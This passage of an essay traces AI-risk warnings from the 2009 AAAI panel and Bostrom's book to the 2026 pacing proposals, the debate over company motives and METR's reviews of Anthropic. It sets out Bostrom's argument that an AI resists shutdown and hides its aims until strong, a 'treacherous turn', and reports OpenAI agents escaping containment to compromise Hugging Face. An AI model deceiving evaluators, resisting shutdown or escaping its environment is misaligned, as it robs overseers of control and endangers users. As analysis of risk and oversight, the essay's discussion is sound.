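In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them "too alarmist". By the time of his talk, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He attributed this mainly to programs finally starting to see and hear, and did not credit the people who had given the warnings.

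This mattered because researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody would supply a description of the surroundings. Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, had driven "blind", in Selman's word. Once a program could recognise what was in front of it, engineers could connect all the older methods to the world. The advance came from neural networks. Their main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman counted the advance as evidence for Moravec's view that progress depends on hardware. He admitted that his field had not foreseen it and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

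The panel was reassured because it expected slow progress, but that forecast proved wrong within a few years. Selman still thought language might be a serious obstacle. A program told that a large ball crashed through a table because "it was made of Styrofoam", for example, has to work out whether "it" refers to the ball or the table. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions easily.

He saw no agreement on what to do. Biologists in 1975 could contain their experiments in sealed laboratories, but face recognition already existed and could not be contained. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, including separate programs that would "watch" an AI as it ran.

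### *Superintelligence* and overpopulation on Mars

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) improved the argument. Warwick had never explained why clever machines would harm people, and Yudkowsky's explanation had reached few readers. Bostrom first argued that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its aim even if the aim was worthless, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He then argued that very different aims lead to the same intermediate steps. The machine will make more paper clips if nobody switches it off or changes its aim, and if it controls more resources. It therefore has a reason to resist people, even if it is not conscious and hates no one.

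The argument also implies that good behaviour in tests would not prove such a machine safe, because behaving well would be its best plan while it was weak. Bostrom called the later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn".

The book is less convincing about how quickly a machine might become superintelligent, because Bostrom had little more evidence on this than Good. Bostrom also tends to picture a machine with one fixed aim. Later chatbots learned by imitating human writing, and it is hard to say whether they have an aim or what it is.

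Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Like Bill Joy, both were famous people speaking outside their own fields, and AI researchers noticed this. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no "realistic path" from current work to such a disaster.

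Andrew Ng gave his best-known answer in a post on Quora. *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity* compares worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the line at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 but was more concerned about jobs. A year later he said that sentient machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away and, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the loss of jobs.

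Ng was right about the programs of 2015, which could not hold a conversation. But his comparison to overpopulation on Mars didn't fit Bostrom's worry, because settlers would have generations to notice the planet filling up, while the problem Bostrom described might leave people very little time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later offered a better comparison, to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng also repeated the mistake of the 1990s by bringing up sentience, which Bostrom's machine didn't need to be dangerous.

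### One sentence in May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write essays and computer programs, on 30 November 2022, and within months millions of people had used it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

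The May 2023 statement differed from earlier warnings mainly in who signed it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had made neural networks work. Critics could not credibly call them outsiders who did not understand the technology, as chemists had said of Drexler. The statement was only one sentence long and did not include the argument for the risk, which had not changed since Bostrom's book.

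Expert opinion had started to shift before ChatGPT. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent, if AI reached human level. The AAAI panel might have called that a low likelihood, but it is far higher than any limit physicists had calculated for the Brookhaven collider, although the survey figure is only an opinion.

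*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the pause letter, while the leaders of all the major companies signed the sentence about extinction. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures, but no AI company leader had signed by the end of that month. The leaders thus endorsed the warning that did not restrict them and mostly did not sign the two that would have. This could reflect self-interest, but it is also consistent with sincere concern, since Drexler sincerely feared assemblers and still opposed a ban.

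In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The *Washington Post* that year quoted critics who thought the doomsday claims sounded "closer to a religion than research", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on how the public discusses such risks. Nanoscientists had made much the same complaint about the Foresight Institute.

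### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Like *Nature*, Alfred Nordmann complained that speculative fears distract people from present harms, but he had no measurements of whether they do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

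Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

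The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms should have fallen. Instead, those ratings rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

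One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with that many tests some differences would be expected by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

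This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence against Nordmann, who worried mainly about ethicists' time and research funding. People filling in a questionnaire don't have to choose between subjects the way a legislator with one afternoon for AI does.

Campaigners also had reason to doubt that warnings of extinction moved the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that participants responded more to nearer harms, such as losing work or damage to mental health.

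### The forecasts of the 1990s

By 2026 it was possible to check many of the predictions that had seemed absurd when Joy read them.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still possible |
| Warwick (1997) | Robots could match human intelligence in ten years | Wrong |
| Moravec (1998) | Human-level machines by 2040 or 2050 | Looks late for software, uncertain for robots |
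| Kurzweil (1999) | A brain's computing power for $1,000 by 2019 | Wrong by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil (1999) | The full range of human mental abilities by 2029 | Still possible |
| Joy (2000) | A breakthrough towards assemblers within 20 years | Wrong |
| Joy (2000) | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Software close, robots behind |
| Reddy (2000) | Society will not spend billions on surpassing people | Wrong |

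In 2019 a graphics processor costing roughly $1,000 could do about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second. That matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed but was only about 1/200 of Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's date for machine intelligence still seems plausible, which suggests that the brain comparison was not a very good guide to when it would arrive.

Joy's date of 2030 now looks much more plausible than it did to his critics. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now did most of the programming at the big AI firms. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of those firms, but other evidence points the same way. In November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical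 amount of computing, but it alarmed cryptographers so much that they formed an emergency review group. Allen (2026) noted that month, in *AI employees sound alarm*, that models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

Programs learned to write and do mathematics while household robots still struggled with chores. This order surprised nearly everyone; Moravec had expected abstract reasoning to come last. Joy had imagined robots that built copies of themselves, and the slow progress in robotics makes that part of his fear less urgent. But a program can copy itself far more easily than a robot can, and runaway copying on networks was the problem Joy knew best.

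The science writer Philip Ball sees the old nanotechnology scare as a reason to doubt today's AI warnings. His *Techno-pipe dreams* points out how closely Joy's warnings resemble those of today's AI leaders and asks readers not to fall for Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" again. The resemblance is real, but it can't show which warnings are wrong. Joy made both of his forecasts in the same essay and the same tone, and the one about AI has aged far better than the one about nanotechnology, even though AI, as Ball says, "didn't seem to be getting very far" at the time.

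### July to December 2026

Silicon Valley was mostly indifferent to Joy's essay when *Wired* published it. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that initially had 1,171 signatures. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

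They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is a more careful statement of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, used Good's phrase in his comment. Seventeen years earlier, the AAAI panel had advised reassuring the public about that idea.

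The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the political setting might explain it. Anthropic had already suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of a model.

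The employees said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. The employees used this problem to argue for an agreement, whereas Ralph Merkle and Max More had used it in 2000 to argue that relinquishment was hopeless. The employees' case was somewhat stronger than Joy's would have been, because training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are much easier to find than a laboratory growing germs.

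In August OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its development work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

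The escape is relevant to the older argument over whether small failures would come before a large one. Some small failures have now happened, so there is the start of an accident record for loss of control, which there never was for grey goo. It is still unclear whether the escape of a few agents is similar enough to a disaster to help people prevent one.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. Labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

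*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and control over the pace of the whole frontier. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

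Amodei still opposed a general pause. He thought it would be infeasible, would deprive people of great benefits and might let authoritarian states build AI first. Drexler made a similar argument about assemblers in 1986. Amodei was more open than Drexler about the drawback, conceding that a careful company that stays in front "also accelerates the field".

Officials were less receptive than the companies. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that there was no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

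The public was closer to the companies' position. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

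By contrast, only 4 per cent of Americans in the winter of 2002 to 2003 expected nanotechnology to make life worse. But the AP-NORC questions don't measure how many people fear extinction, because someone worried only about losing a job could also say that AI is moving too fast and want people to stay in control of it.

### Do the companies warn in order to sell?

The lighter form of the charge is that companies are boasting when they call their products dangerous. Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna made a more serious case in *Scientific American* in 2023, under a headline about "end-of-humanity hype". Hoes and Gilardi cite them for the view that stories about human extinction draw attention away from demonstrated harms and suit the interests of technology companies.

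By 2026 critics had much more evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling people about a possible $30 trillion market. Amodei's own essay supports the critics, since he wrote that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for responsible practices, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way. Warnings may therefore help a company attract staff and customers even if its leader believes them.

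David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, focused on the proposed law. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written to benefit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as reasoning that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". As a hypothetical example, if they cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on them, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would have to spend twice its revenue. The logic is sound, and large firms in other industries have profited from similar rules.

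A legal limit on the pace of AI development might also suit the leading companies. Racing each other is expensive, but companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might be sued for running a cartel. A law would let them save the money without that risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger seriously, provides the most specific evidence in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which discusses a leaked draft of a bill by Anthropic. He judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that feared its own product above all else would have little reason to override rules that already bound it, though it might sincerely prefer one national law to many state ones.

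Some of the replies are strong. The warning is older than the companies, so they can't have invented it to sell anything. Some of the people repeating it, including Hinton, have left the industry. Many of the July signatories presumably own shares that would lose value if governments slowed their employers down. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its releases, a small but real sacrifice when companies are racing each other. The warnings have also been poor advertising, because they annoyed the officials whose help the companies wanted.

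Sacks's argument about fixed costs also applies to only part of the plan. If the 60- to 90-day wait covered only the strongest models, it would delay the leading labs but not a startup with a small model. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, because anyone can download some of them and remove the safeguards. That may be true, but a law that covered small models would affect far more companies, which makes Sacks's worry about startups more reasonable.

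The critics disagree about what should be done. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He thought worried companies should slow down on their own, and that product liability would discipline them better than a system of approvals, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability works well when a product injures somebody who can sue, but it works badly for the danger in question because no developer could pay for the full damage.

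Unlike Sacks, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought regulation was necessary and that the government should not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf likewise wanted somebody other than Amodei to set the pace. Both saw the companies' self-interest as a reason for more independent rules. Their conclusion follows better from the evidence than Sacks's does, since a self-interested warning can still be true, and a bad draft by one company doesn't show that Congress would be wrong to write its own.

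### Outside reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of the outside checking. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The AAAI panel had been reassured by the same reason in 2009, and it holds only while the models remain weak. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from the company's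 internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not do so or remove anything.

A second review in November drew on much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

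Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a building with staff from AI labs, it admits that some of its people have close social ties to them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. An accountant with such ties to a bank could not audit it. The November review shows that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public, which is reassuring about METR's honesty, but the review gives METR no power to stop anything.

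The National Research Council was independent of Drexler and did not need his permission, but it did not review his proposal for molecular manufacturing until 2006, twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, when it had only calculations to examine. METR can study existing systems, and it published its second assessment of the July models in under four months. Even that was slow compared with the pace of AI development. Allen reported that by late November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it would be safe to release their companies' newest internal models.
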